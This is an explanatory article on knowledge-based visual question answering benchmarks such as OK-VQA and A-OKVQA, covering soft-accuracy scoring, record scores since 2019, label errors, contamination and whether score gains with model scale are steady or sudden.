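# Pretraining scale and knowledge-based visual question answering: are the gains steady or sudden?

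## What knowledge-based visual questions test and how they are scored

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and must answer the question. Most early test questions were about things anyone can see in the picture, such as the number of apples or the colour of a bowl. Knowledge-based VQA questions also require a fact or some common sense that the image does not show. Scores on these questions have risen a great deal as models and their training data have grown. Researchers disagree about whether the rise is a steady climb that forecasters can extrapolate or a series of flat stretches and jumps.

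*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a stuffed toy bear with the question "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?" Any decent object recogniser can identify the toy bear, but nothing in the image points to a president. The answerer must already know that the toy is a teddy bear and that its name goes back to Theodore Roosevelt and a hunting trip in 1902.

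A system can therefore fail by misreading the image, lacking the fact, or not connecting the two, and the score is the same in each case. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of university-level questions, examines 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images. It attributes 35% of the errors to perception, 26% to faulty reasoning and only 29% to missing knowledge, even though the questions demand a lot of knowledge.

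Knowledge-based visual questions require different kinds of knowledge. Some need commonsense, such as knowing that people carry umbrellas to stay dry, which people pick up from daily life and rarely see written down. Others need factual recall, such as the year a landmark opened, which reasoning alone cannot supply. Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *A-OKVQA*, had annotators sort 1,000 questions by the knowledge they require. Most needed commonsense about human behaviour or "visual knowledge" (for instance, that muted colours suggest the 1950s), though the line between the two was blurred. Fewer needed physical intuition or the sort of fact that a knowledge base holds. All six models compared did worse on knowledge-base facts than on commonsense; the best, GPV-2, scored 25.2% on the facts and 39.8% on commonsense. An overall score therefore averages different abilities and depends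 on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

### The benchmarks

OK-VQA was a response to the standard VQA dataset, in which crowd workers had judged that a child of ten or younger could answer more than 78% of a sample of questions. Marino and colleagues asked workers to write questions that would fool a "smart robot" about random photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They filtered 86,700 questions by hand down to 34,921. They then capped the number of questions with the same most common answer and removed those on which no two annotators agreed, which left 14,055. OK-VQA uses a direct-answer format, in which the model writes its own answer.

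The best system in Marino and colleagues' paper scored 27.84%, when the record on the standard dataset was 72.41%. A model given only the question scored 14.93%, so the image matters. But replacing a small image network (ResNet-18) with a much deeper one (ResNet-152) raised the score only from 23.64% to 26.41%. They concluded that the difficulty lay in finding the right knowledge and reasoning with it.

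A-OKVQA, the successor to OK-VQA, has 24,903 questions, also about COCO photographs. Schwenk and colleagues thought OK-VQA relied too much on simple lookup, and they wanted questions that also need some reasoning. They discarded any question that an existing VQA model answered correctly. Each remaining question has ten free-form answers and four multiple-choice options, so it can be used in either format.

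Multiple-choice and open-ended questions measure different things. One entry in the Allen Institute for AI's *A-OKVQA* repository has the question "What is the man by the bags awaiting?" and the options skateboarder, train, delivery and cab. The annotator's explanation for "cab" rules out the other options: trains do not run on the street, nobody brings luggage to wait for a delivery, and the skateboarder is already there. Without the options, "bus" or "a friend" would be a sensible guess.

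Multiple-choice options can help a model find the right answer even without the question. Schwenk and colleagues gave CLIP, a network that measures how well a piece of text fits an image, the image and the four options but not the question. It picked the right option 53.9% of the time, but scored only 2.3% when it had to choose from a large vocabulary of answers instead.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) came out as a preprint in late 2018 and at a conference in 2019. Its 290,000 questions cover 110,000 film scenes and are mostly about what people want, why they act and what will happen next. The model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales, and the main score counts a question only if both choices are right. Random guessing would score 25% on each choice and 6.25% on the pair. In *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), the paper that introduced VCR, people scored 91%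 on answers and 85% on the pair. The paper's own model scored 65.1% on answers, 67.3% on rationales and 44.0% on the pair, which is almost exactly the product of its two separate scores. If both separate scores rise steadily, their product rises slowly at first and faster later, which is one of several ways that scoring can change the shape of a curve.

The wrong options in VCR are correct answers to other questions. Each answer appears once as the right option and three times as a wrong one, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is right. A text model that received only the options scored 27.7%, barely above chance. It scored 53.9% when it also received the question but still no image.

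MMMU has 11,550 questions in 30 university subjects, taken from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, with images that range from paintings to chemical structures. Language models could answer some of these questions, too, without any visual input, according to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a stricter revision of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | First released | Questions | Images | Format | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
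| OK-VQA | 2019 | 14,055 | COCO photographs | Direct answer | Close to 0% |
| A-OKVQA | 2022 | 24,903 | COCO photographs | Direct answer and multiple choice | 0.06% direct, 25.4% multiple choice |
| VCR | 2018 | About 290,000 | Film scenes | Multiple choice, answer then rationale | 25% per stage, 6.25% for both |
| MMMU | 2023 | 11,550 | Diagrams, charts, photographs and others | 94% multiple choice | 23.9% |

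### Soft accuracy

Scoring multiple choice is a matter of counting correct picks. Direct answers are harder to mark, because people word the same answer differently and sometimes disagree. The usual solution is soft accuracy, which gives credit according to how many human annotators wrote the same answer as the model. If *n* annotators out of ten gave answer *a*, the short form of the rule is

$$\text{Acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

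Under the basic rule, an answer gets full marks if it matches those of at least three annotators. The official evaluation code, as *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) explains, leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies this rule to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. VQA's *Results Format Overview* says this keeps machine scores consistent with human ones. A person's answer can only be compared with those of the other nine annotators. After averaging, an answer scores 30% for one match, 60% for two, 90% for three, and 100% for four or more.

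OK-VQA has only five answers per question, so Marino and colleagues count each answer twice to fit the formula. In an invented example for the teddy bear, three annotators write "Teddy Roosevelt", one writes "Theodore Roosevelt" and one writes "Roosevelt". Doubling makes the counts six, two and two. A model that writes "Teddy Roosevelt" gets min(6/3, 1) = 1, or 100%, and leaving out any one annotator doesn't change the score.

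A model that writes "Theodore Roosevelt" has two matches. Eight of the ten sets of nine include both matches, so the score for each is 2/3. The other two sets include only one match, so the score for each is 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6, or 60%. A model that writes "President Roosevelt" scores 0, even though its answer is correct.

A single answer on OK-VQA can only score 0, 60 or 100%. An answer that matches just one annotator scores 60% there but 30% on A-OKVQA, where the ten answers are separate. This difference alone makes direct-answer scores on the two benchmarks hard to compare. Such single matches are not rare, since the Allen Institute for AI's *Browse through OK-VQA!* page notes that annotators often disagreed because the questions were difficult.

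A perfect score is still possible in principle, because at least two annotators agreed on an answer to every question that survived filtering. But some of the reference answers are bad. Reichman, Sundar and colleagues judged in *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2* that 41.4% of the dataset needed correcting and a further 10.6% needed removing.

Smaller scoring choices also affect the results. The official code puts answers in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips articles before matching. Marino and colleagues also reduced words to their stems, so that "dogs" matches "dog", and the Allen Institute for AI later released a version 1.1 with the same questions and a better stemming method. The accuracy formula varies between papers. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) uses the short form, under which a match with one OK-VQA annotator scores 66.7% instead of 60%. If a fifth of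 a model's answers matched only one annotator, the choice of formula would change its total by 1.3 points.

### Models, compute and test settings

Most multimodal models join two separately trained networks, a vision encoder and a pretrained language model called the backbone. The vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connecting module converts these vectors into the form the backbone uses for words. The backbone then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and writes the answer word by word.

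ClipCap, an early and simple design that Schwenk and colleagues adapted for A-OKVQA, uses a small trained network to pass CLIP's image features to the language model GPT-2 as if they were words. Later designs differ mainly in the connector. Yue and colleagues describe BLIP-2 as connecting its vision encoder to its backbone with a set of learned queries, and Qwen-VL as using a layer of cross-attention. In all of these designs, the backbone was trained on a great deal of text before it received any images, and much of its information about presidents and toy bears comes from that text.

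Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the networks. Training tokens are the pieces of text, roughly short words or parts of words, that a model processes during training; in a multimodal model the image vectors count as well. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and a common rule of thumb puts it at

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A backbone with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. (The rule overstates the cost when developers freeze part of the network, since frozen parameters need no updates.) Ten times the compute can mean ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times each,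 so a plot of scores against parameters and a plot against compute need not look alike, even for the same models.

Scores also depend on how much help the model gets. In a zero-shot test, which Yue and colleagues used, the model answers without solved examples or training on the benchmark. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains a few solved examples. Schwenk and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 ten solved examples and no image, and it scored 11.5% on direct answers. A fine-tuned model has trained on the benchmark's training set, where it learns the style of the expected answers as well as their content.

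That last advantage can be large. Using the same CLIP features, Schwenk and colleagues scored 0.7% on direct answers zero-shot and 7.1% after training a small extra layer. Their multiple-choice score rose from 45.7% to 51.0%. A model whose general training mix included the OK-VQA training questions belongs with the fine-tuned models, even if its developers label it differently.

### Steady, sudden, and the three axes

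A rise is steady if the score goes up by about the same number of points each time scale grows by a fixed factor. This log-linear trend can be written as *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*x*), where *x* is parameters, tokens or compute and *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in *x*. The trend cannot continue forever because no score can exceed 100%, but flattening near the top does not make the rise sudden.

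A rise is sudden if the score barely changes over a wide range of scale and then, within a narrow range, climbs far above the smaller models' trend, with a gap clearly larger than those models' scatter around it. Suppose three models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters take a four-option test. Scores of 30, 40 and 50% show a steady rise. Scores of 26, 27 and 55% suggest a sudden one, because extrapolating from the two smaller models gives 28% for the largest, 27 points below its actual score. The score might still have climbed smoothly between 10 and 100 billion parameters, and checking this would require testing a model in between.

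The choice of horizontal axis also matters. If the axis is model scale, each point is a finished model, ideally from a single family with the same data and training method, so that only size or compute differs. If it is progress within one training run, each point is a snapshot of the same model after more tokens. If it is calendar time, each point is the best published score at a given date.

A curve can be smooth on one of these axes and stepped on another. A backbone that has only read text cannot use an image until developers attach a vision encoder and train the connection. During that training run, its score on image questions stays near the minimum and then rises sharply, but the scores of the finished models in the same family, from small to large, may still lie on a straight line. Similarly, if every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points and developers train a model with a hundred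 times more compute once every three years, the score rises steadily with compute, but the record over time stays flat for three years and then jumps by 20 points.

A sudden gain with scale can also look steady over time. If a score jumps between 10 and 20 billion parameters, but developers take four years to move through that range, scores plotted by date will rise gradually. Systems plotted by date also differ in much more than size. The Allen Institute for AI's *Submitting to the leaderboard* page, which is no longer current, ranks OK-VQA systems from 14.93% for a model that isn't shown the image to 61.11% for one called Prophet. Some entries in between improved their scores by adding Wikipedia passages to a model of the same size.

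## Best scores since 2019 and why they levelled off

The record score on OK-VQA rose from 27.8% in 2019 to 64.5% in September 2022, then by barely two points over the next fifteen months. The table below tracks the record to the end of 2024. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021) collected the scores up to 2021 in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*. Most of those from 2022 and 2023 are listed on Papers With Code 2's community leaderboard, *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on OK-VQA*. Flamingo's score comes from another leaderboard, Codesota, and the last row comes from *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024).

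| Date | System | Parameters | Setting | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | MUTAN with ArticleNet | – | Fine-tuned | 27.8 |
| 2020 | Mucko | – | Fine-tuned | 29.2 |
| 2020 | ConceptBert | – | Fine-tuned | 33.7 |
| 2021 | KRISP | – | Fine-tuned | 38.9 |
| 2021 | MAVEx | – | Fine-tuned | 39.4 |
| September 2021 | PICa | 175 billion | Few-shot, 16 examples | 48.0 |
| April 2022 | Flamingo | 80 billion | Few-shot | 57.8 |
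| June 2022 | REVIVE | – | Fine-tuned, several models combined | 58.0 |
| September 2022 | PaLI | 17 billion | Fine-tuned | 64.5 |
| March 2023 | PaLM-E | 562 billion | General-purpose model | 66.1 |
| December 2023 | PaLI-X-VPD | 55 billion | Fine-tuned | 66.8 |
| December 2024 | PaliGemma 2 | 28 billion | Fine-tuned | 71.2 |

Most systems up to MAVEx trained on the OK-VQA questions and looked up facts in sources such as Wikipedia or ConceptNet, a database of commonsense statements. PICa, built by Yang and colleagues, instead used one program to describe the image in a sentence and GPT-3 to answer the question from that description after reading 16 solved examples. GPT-3 scored 30.1% from the question alone, which would have beaten the 2019 record. Since 2022, most record holders have been large Google models that process the image directly.

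The table has some weaknesses. Papers With Code 2 lists Flamingo at 50.6%, which appears to be its zero-shot score. It also has no entry for KAT, a December 2021 system that combined GPT-3's output with facts from Wikidata, according to *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (Saha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The record in early 2022 was therefore probably higher than PICa's 48.0%.

The record rose 36.7 points between June 2019 and September 2022, or about 11 a year, but only 6.7 points between then and December 2024, or about 3 a year. Progress was slowest from September 2022 to December 2023, at 1.8 points a year.

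Progress in the first period was very uneven. Until the summer of 2021, the record rose by about 5 points a year. PICa then raised it by 8.6 points, helped by a far larger language model than its predecessors had used, and a year later PaLI scored another 16.5 points higher. About 25 of the period's 36.7 points therefore came within roughly twelve months. It is more accurate to describe this as one very fast year than as the two big jumps that a chart of only MAVEx, PICa and PaLI would show, because Flamingo and REVIVE fall between PICa and PaLI.

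### Claims above 71%

Several sources give higher scores than PaliGemma 2's, but each needs checking. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on OK-VQA*, a third leaderboard, mistakenly ranks a system called LAMP first with 80.7%. *LAMP* (2026) presents an attack that makes tiny changes to images so that models answer wrongly, and the 80.7% measures how well the attack works.

Two papers from 2025 do measure answering. *Fine-Grained Knowledge Structuring and Retrieval for Visual Question Answering* reports 75.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in a zero-shot test, and 77.2% when a search method called KU-RAG gave it relevant text. *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* reports 77.8% for Wiki-PRF, a 7-billion-parameter system that searches Wikipedia, and calls this a new record. Wiki-PRF's underlying model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 72.4% without the search.

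These scores may rest on more generous marking than the official soft accuracy. The KU-RAG paper says only that it used "accuracy", and the Wiki-PRF paper gives a scoring rule for its two main benchmarks but not for OK-VQA. The KU-RAG paper also reports that LLaVA-NeXT, an open 7-billion-parameter model, scored 73.3% in a zero-shot test, which is a stronger reason for doubt. That is higher than PaliGemma 2 scored with four times the parameters and training on the benchmark. It is also slightly higher than the 73.0% of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same comparison, even though on InfoSeek, a test of rarer facts, LLaVA-NeXT scored 6.4% and the Qwen model 27.0%. A rule that gives full marks for matching any one annotator would raise every score and narrow the gaps between models in this way, but neither paper says it used one.

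Other work from the same year reports much lower scores. *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2025) presents 63.2% as an advance over systems at about 62%, although PaLI-X-VPD had reached 66.8% almost two years earlier. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which follows the PaliGemma 2 fine-tuning procedure, reports 71.1% for the largest of three Gemma 3 models. Two Google model families thus scored about 71% after the same kind of training, so that is the best-supported figure for the highest OK-VQA score. Even if Wiki-PRF's 77.8% is correct, it would mean a gain of 4.3 points a year since September 2022, less than half the earlier rate.

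### A-OKVQA and VCR

A-OKVQA shows a similar slowdown. The scores below are from HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On A Okvqa*, except the last row, which is from Steiner and colleagues.

| Date | System | Direct answer (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | GPV-2 | 40.7 | 53.7 |
| November 2022 | PromptCap | 59.6 | 73.2 |
| March 2023 | Prophet | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| December 2023 | PaLI-X-VPD | 68.2 | 80.4 |
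| December 2023 | SMoLA-PaLI-X | 70.6 | 83.8 |
| December 2024 | PaliGemma 2 | 71.2 | 87.0 |

(HyperAI also gives KRISP 42.2% in both formats. That looks like a copying error, since GPV-2 was the best model that Schwenk and colleagues tested.)

The direct-answer record gained 19 points in the first five months, 11 in the next thirteen, and less than one in the year after that. The last gain is doubtful because PaliGemma 2's scores are for the validation questions, which may be a little easier than the test questions. The system that scored 63.2% on OK-VQA got 62.9% on A-OKVQA's validation questions and 60.9% on its test questions. The multiple-choice record slowed less, rising about 3 points in 2024.

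The steep early rise in A-OKVQA scores is weak evidence of how fast models were improving. By June 2022 GPT-3 was two years old and developers were already using it for OK-VQA, but GPV-2 and the other early A-OKVQA entries were weaker systems. Much of the first jump came from applying existing methods to a new benchmark. After that, scores on the two benchmarks moved closely together. PromptCap scored 60.4% on OK-VQA and 59.6% on A-OKVQA, and PaLI-X-VPD scored 66.8% and 68.2%. The A-OKVQA curve is therefore not independent evidence of a slowdown, since largely the same systems produced the scores on both benchmarks.

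Neither Papers With Code 2 nor HyperAI lists a human score for these benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much models could still improve. VCR would be a useful third case because it has a human score. People scored 85% on its paired questions. If VCR records had levelled off far below that, bad reference answers would be a poor explanation, because people were scored against the same answers.

### Wrong and ambiguous reference answers

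One possible reason for the slowdown is that the answers still marked wrong often reflect flaws in the dataset rather than in the models. Reichman and colleagues wanted to correct about 5,800 OK-VQA questions and remove about 1,500, which would leave fewer than half of the dataset unchanged.

These figures do not translate directly into a ceiling, because a flawed question can still give some credit for a correct answer. One of five annotators may have made a spelling mistake, for instance, while the other four agree. Suppose a perfect system gets full marks on the 48.0% of questions that were sound, nothing on the 10.6% that needed removing, and an average credit of *p* on the 41.4% that needed correcting. Its score would then be

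$$\text{ceiling} = 48.0 + 41.4 \times p$$

If corrections were mostly cosmetic and *p* were 1, the ceiling would be 89.4%. If a correct answer typically matched only one of the five annotators, *p* would be 0.6 and the ceiling 72.8%, very close to the scores of PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3. But if *p* were 0.8, the ceiling would be 81.1%, and nobody has published a value for *p*. A fine-tuned model can also exceed the ceiling because it learns some of the annotators' habits and mistakes from training on the benchmark.

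Some flaws came from processing rather than from the annotators. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) points out that the word-stemming in the first version of OK-VQA produced non-words such as "poni tail". A model that writes "pony tail" matches this only if the evaluator stems its answer the same way. Version 1.1 fixed many such cases, but the reference answers printed in Saha and colleagues' 2026 paper still include older forms such as "refriger" and "circl".

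The flaws may also hide real differences between models. When Reichman and colleagues retrained several leading systems on their corrected version, KAT extended its lead over the others. If label errors had only lowered every score by the same proportion, KAT's relative lead would have stayed the same.

A-OKVQA allows another check because the same questions come in two formats, direct answer and multiple choice. Multiple choice avoids the problem of matching a free-form answer to the annotators' wording. On the validation questions, at the higher of two image resolutions, the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 scored 67.9% on direct answers and 82.5% on multiple choice. The 28-billion-parameter version scored 71.2% and 87.0%. The larger model made about a quarter fewer errors on multiple choice but only about a tenth fewer on direct answers. This would be expected if many of the remaining direct-answer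 errors are good answers in different words, but it doesn't prove that, because a better model may also be better at ruling out bad options.

The same family's scores on OK-VQA are mixed evidence for a ceiling near 71%. At the lower image resolution, the score rose by 3.8 points from the 3-billion to the 10-billion version and by another 3.2 points to the 28-billion version, so there was little sign of flattening. At the higher resolution, the gains were 4.5 and 2.0 points, a sharper slowdown. Each score is an average over five training runs that differed by only a few tenths of a point, so chance in training doesn't easily explain the difference between resolutions. Label errors probably slow the rise in direct-answer scores, but these results don't show that models have reached a ceiling.

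### Did the models themselves stop improving?

Although the record barely moved, developers were getting more out of each parameter, which suggests that newer models were still improving at combining images with outside knowledge. PaLI reached 64.5% in 2022 with 17 billion parameters. Just over two years later, a PaliGemma 2 model with 3 billion parameters reached 64.2%, and the 28-billion version beat PaLM-E with a twentieth of its parameters.

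Progress is also easier to see in models that were not trained on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues report 5.9% for Frozen, an early multimodal model with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and between 16% and 18% for PICa, both without solved examples. Flamingo reached 50.6% in April 2022. If GPT-4o's 75.5% was marked by something like the official rule, these scores kept rising well past the point where the fine-tuned record slowed down. The fine-tuned models started from higher scores, so they had less room to improve. They also depend on a good training set, which stayed the same size throughout.

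Outside OK-VQA, InfoSeek has 1.3 million questions about specific things with Wikipedia articles, so commonsense is of little help. *Knowledge-based Visual Question Answer with Multimodal Processing, Retrieval and Filtering* reports that, without a search tool, BLIP-2 (early 2023) scored 12.5%, GPT-4V 14.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) 23.7%. Wiki-PRF's search and extra training raised Qwen's score to 42.8%. On Encyclopedic VQA, which tests knowledge of species and landmarks, the much newer Qwen model scored only 20.3%, compared with 28.1% for GPT-4V. Even a recent 7-billion-parameter model can store only a limited number of rare facts.

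The InfoSeek scores count against a general stall, and they suggest that gains on OK-VQA are small because models already know most of the facts it tests. KU-RAG's search added 2.3 points to GPT-4o's InfoSeek score and 1.7 points to its OK-VQA score, and the KU-RAG paper attributes the smaller gain to what the model already knew. Once models know most of the facts in a benchmark, better access to facts can't raise the score much. The remaining lost points come from misread images, faulty reasoning and disagreement about the wording of answers.

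### Whether people stopped keeping score

Some of the apparent plateau comes from outdated leaderboards. The newest entry on Papers With Code 2 is from March 2024 and its top entry is from December 2023, so PaliGemma 2's 71.2% is missing. Codesota is even further behind. Its April 2026 data still ranked PaLI-X first at 66.1% and included no model newer than GPT-4V, at 64.3%. A chart based on either site would wrongly show that progress had stopped completely, because neither site has kept up with new results.

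Model developers dropped OK-VQA at different times. Google still reported scores on it for PaliGemma 2 in December 2024 and for Gemma 3 in March 2025. But the Gemma 3 report also includes MMMU, whose university-level questions are harder and mostly multiple choice. MMMU is more attractive to a developer who wants to show off a strong model, because much of the remaining gap on OK-VQA may be due to the answer key. Researchers who work on search methods have moved to different benchmarks. The Wiki-PRF experiments centre on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic VQA, and OK-VQA appears only among the "more benchmarks" at the end.

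Researchers still use OK-VQA, though less often. Awesome Papers, a curated directory, lists 39 papers in its multimodal collection that used OK-VQA between 2021 and 2026, with a peak of ten in 2023. Because editors choose the papers, the list is weak evidence about the whole field. *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Question Answering via Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2025) still used the official score for OK-VQA and for direct answers on A-OKVQA, and compared its method with PaLM-E.

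Recent papers often report benchmark scores that cannot be added to the series of records. Saha and colleagues kept only questions whose main answer was among the 500 most common, required an exact match, and reached 39.4%. MAVEx also scored 39.4% in 2021, but on the full test, so the two results are not comparable. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared training methods on 500 validation questions from A-OKVQA, and the best method raised a model's score from 46.8% to 52.2%. Both studies compared variants of one system, which does not require a competitive score.

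Neglect therefore explains why the leaderboards stayed flat after December 2023, but not why progress had slowed before then. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Google published new OK-VQA results for PaLM-E, PaLI-X and PaLI-X-VPD, which raised the record by only 2.3 points.

### Training on the benchmark's images and questions

Record scores can also overstate how much a model knows. OK-VQA has 9,009 training questions and 5,046 test questions, and its rules allow fine-tuning on the training questions. This teaches a model a style of answering, which matters a great deal under soft accuracy. PICa's best version scored 17.1% with no solved examples and 40.8% with one, which it picked from the training questions for its similarity to the test question. One example can supply hardly any knowledge, so most of that gain probably came from showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give.

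Fine-tuned scores also depend on how carefully developers choose the training settings. *PaliGemma* (2024) lists ten passes over the OK-VQA training questions with settings specific to that benchmark. For the 28-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, Steiner and colleagues tried seven learning rates, which control how strongly each training step changes the model. On questions held out from the training set, the best rate gave 65.4% and the worst 46.4%. Record scores of this kind come from models adapted to one test, so users of the general model should expect lower scores.

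Images are a less obvious route. The OK-VQA test questions use photographs from the validation set of COCO, one of the most widely used image collections in the field. Yang and colleagues measured how much familiarity with COCO can help. PICa's basic version scored 42.0% with captions from a program trained on COCO's training images, and 37.0% with captions from the same kind of program trained on another collection. In the full version the gap was 2.9 points. The COCO-trained program had not seen the test photographs, only others from the same source with captions in the same style.

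A model trained on the test photographs with their human captions could gain more. PICa scored 53.3% when Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3 all five human captions for each test image, compared with 46.9% when they used machine captions. That 6.4-point difference is a rough estimate of how much memorised captions might have helped a system like PICa. Newer models process the image directly, so they probably have less to gain.

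The most serious case is a model that has trained on the test questions and answers, which have been publicly available since 2019. Marino and colleagues state on the OK-VQA website that the benchmark shares no question-image pairs with A-OKVQA, so training on A-OKVQA does not by itself cause this problem. The same photograph could still appear in both with different questions. Using these benchmarks for both training and evaluation is also common, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes their design as suited to both purposes for large models.

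PaliGemma 2 allows a rough check for leaked test answers. A model that had memorised them should do better on the test than on comparable questions held out from the training set. All three model sizes scored higher on the test, by 6.6, 6.7 and 5.8 points from smallest to largest. However, larger models tend to memorise more, so leakage should have made the gap grow with size, but the largest model had the smallest gap. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions, or extra training data for the final models, would explain the pattern at least as well as leakage.

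## The view that scores rise steadily with scale

Researchers who hold this view claim that scores rise smoothly with scale within one family of models, and that the small models' scores can be used to predict those of the large ones. The models in a family must be trained by the same recipe and differ only in size or amount of data. The claim does not cover record scores by date, which come from models trained by many recipes, and it allows some families to improve faster than others. A sudden rise within one family would be evidence against it.

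The idea comes from research on text models. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls predictably as developers add parameters, data or compute. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues revised these scaling curves and argued that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* that developers of text models can now "anticipate benchmark scores before a single training run completes", and they want to do the same for models that read images. If the trend holds, a developer can train a few cheap models and decide from their scores whether an expensive one is worth building.

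### Flamingo and other families in three sizes

Some of the earliest evidence on knowledge-based questions came from Flamingo, the DeepMind system that led OK-VQA in April 2022. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built it in three sizes, with about 3, 9 and 80 billion parameters. All three use the same vision encoder, but they differ in the backbone, a Chinchilla language model of 1.4, 7 or 70 billion parameters, and in the layers that feed image information into it. Alayrac and colleagues froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the connecting parts, so the three versions differ mainly in the size of their language model.

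They tested each size on OK-VQA with 0, 4 and 32 solved examples in the prompt. The prompt with 0 examples, called "zero-shot", still contained two questions and answers from the task, but without their images. The first three rows below give the scores in per cent, and the last two give the gains in points per tenfold increase in total parameters.

| Flamingo on OK-VQA | 0 examples | 4 examples | 32 examples |
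|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 41.2 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
| 9 billion parameters | 44.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| 80 billion parameters | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| Points per tenfold, 3 to 9 billion | 7.3 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| Points per tenfold, 9 to 80 billion | 6.2 | 8.5 | 7.2 |

Scores rise with model size in every column, and if anything the gains slow down. A straight line through the scores of the two smaller models predicts 51.7% for the largest model without examples, only 1.1 points too high. With four examples, the same method predicts 61.2%, 3.8 points too high.

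Much of this slowdown comes from the choice of axis. The smallest Flamingo has 3 billion parameters, but fewer than half are in its language model. From the first size to the second, the language model grew fivefold while the total tripled. For each tenfold increase in the language model's parameters alone, scores rise by 5.0 and then 5.9 points without examples, 8.6 and then 8.1 with four, and 7.3 and then 6.8 with 32. Each set of scores therefore lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Either axis is valid, but a forecaster has to pick one before extrapolating and keep to it.

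How fast Flamingo's OK-VQA score rises with model size also depends on how many examples the model is given. Over the whole range of sizes, the score rises by 6.6 points per tenfold increase in size without examples and by 9.9 with four. The first four examples add 2.1 points for the smallest model, 4.6 for the middle one and 6.8 for the largest. The next 28 add 2.6, 1.7 and 0.4 points, in the same order, so larger models gain more from the first four examples and less from the rest.

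Results from three model sizes cannot rule out a sudden jump between them. The largest model is almost nine times the size of the middle one, and a score that stayed at 51% up to 40 billion parameters and then jumped to 57.8% would produce the same table. But if a larger model never scores lower than a smaller one, a jump between two neighbouring sizes can be no larger than the gap between their scores, and the widest gap in the table is 8.1 points. That rules out a jump from near zero to a high score within this range, though one could have happened below 3 billion parameters.

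Alayrac and colleagues also warn that OK-VQA was one of five benchmarks they used to make design decisions, so its scores may be slightly inflated. That probably affects the level of the scores more than how steeply they rise with scale. Scores also rise with scale on most of the 11 benchmarks they kept out of the design process, although on a few the largest model did no better than a smaller one, or did worse.

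Google's later PaLI models offer only a rough comparison. PaLI-X, with 55 billion parameters, scored 1.6 points higher on OK-VQA than PaLI did with 17 billion. That is roughly 3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, well below Flamingo's rate. This is weak evidence against the steady view, because that view covers only models that share a training recipe, and PaLI-X was a new model with its own. Both scores are also high enough that bad reference answers may be limiting them.

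PaliGemma 2 is a fairer test, since its three sizes had the same training. At the lower image resolution, its OK-VQA gains were 7.3 and then 7.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is almost perfectly log-linear. At the higher resolution, the gains were 8.6 and then 4.5 points per tenfold increase, which on its own would suggest that progress was running out. With only three sizes, it is hard to say which trend would continue in larger models.

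### Forty backbones trained from scratch

Flamingo used ready-made backbones, so the effect of their size could not be separated from the effects of other differences in their training. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, avoided this problem by training their own. Their 40 backbones share the same architecture and source of text, and cover every combination of five sizes (340 million, 1 billion, 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) and eight amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens. Among the trained backbones, training compute varies by a factor of more than 700.

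Han and colleagues then gave every backbone the same visual training. They attached a vision encoder called MetaCLIP and first trained only the connector, on a million captioned images. They then fine-tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with images, presenting the data in the same order each time. Any difference between two finished models should therefore come from the backbone's size or the amount of text it was trained on. The researchers also extracted answers from rambling replies, because small models often put the right option inside a longer sentence and would otherwise score lower for their phrasing.

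They tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups. On two of the groups, General and Knowledge, scores rose consistently with both model size and the amount of text data, and the curves for the two groups looked alike. This is good support for the steady view, because a sudden jump is much harder to miss with a grid of 40 models than with three sizes. It also shows that training on more text, with no extra images, makes a model better at answering questions about images.

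The other two groups showed less regular patterns. Scores on reading text and charts in images depended much more on model size than on the amount of text data. On the Vision-Centric group, which includes counting and spatial puzzles, the small models stopped improving early as the amount of text grew, while the largest kept improving. A plot of those scores against size would look rather flat for backbones trained on little text and would rise only at the larger sizes for those trained on a lot. Even with one training recipe, the shape of the curve depends on the kind of question and the values of the other variables.

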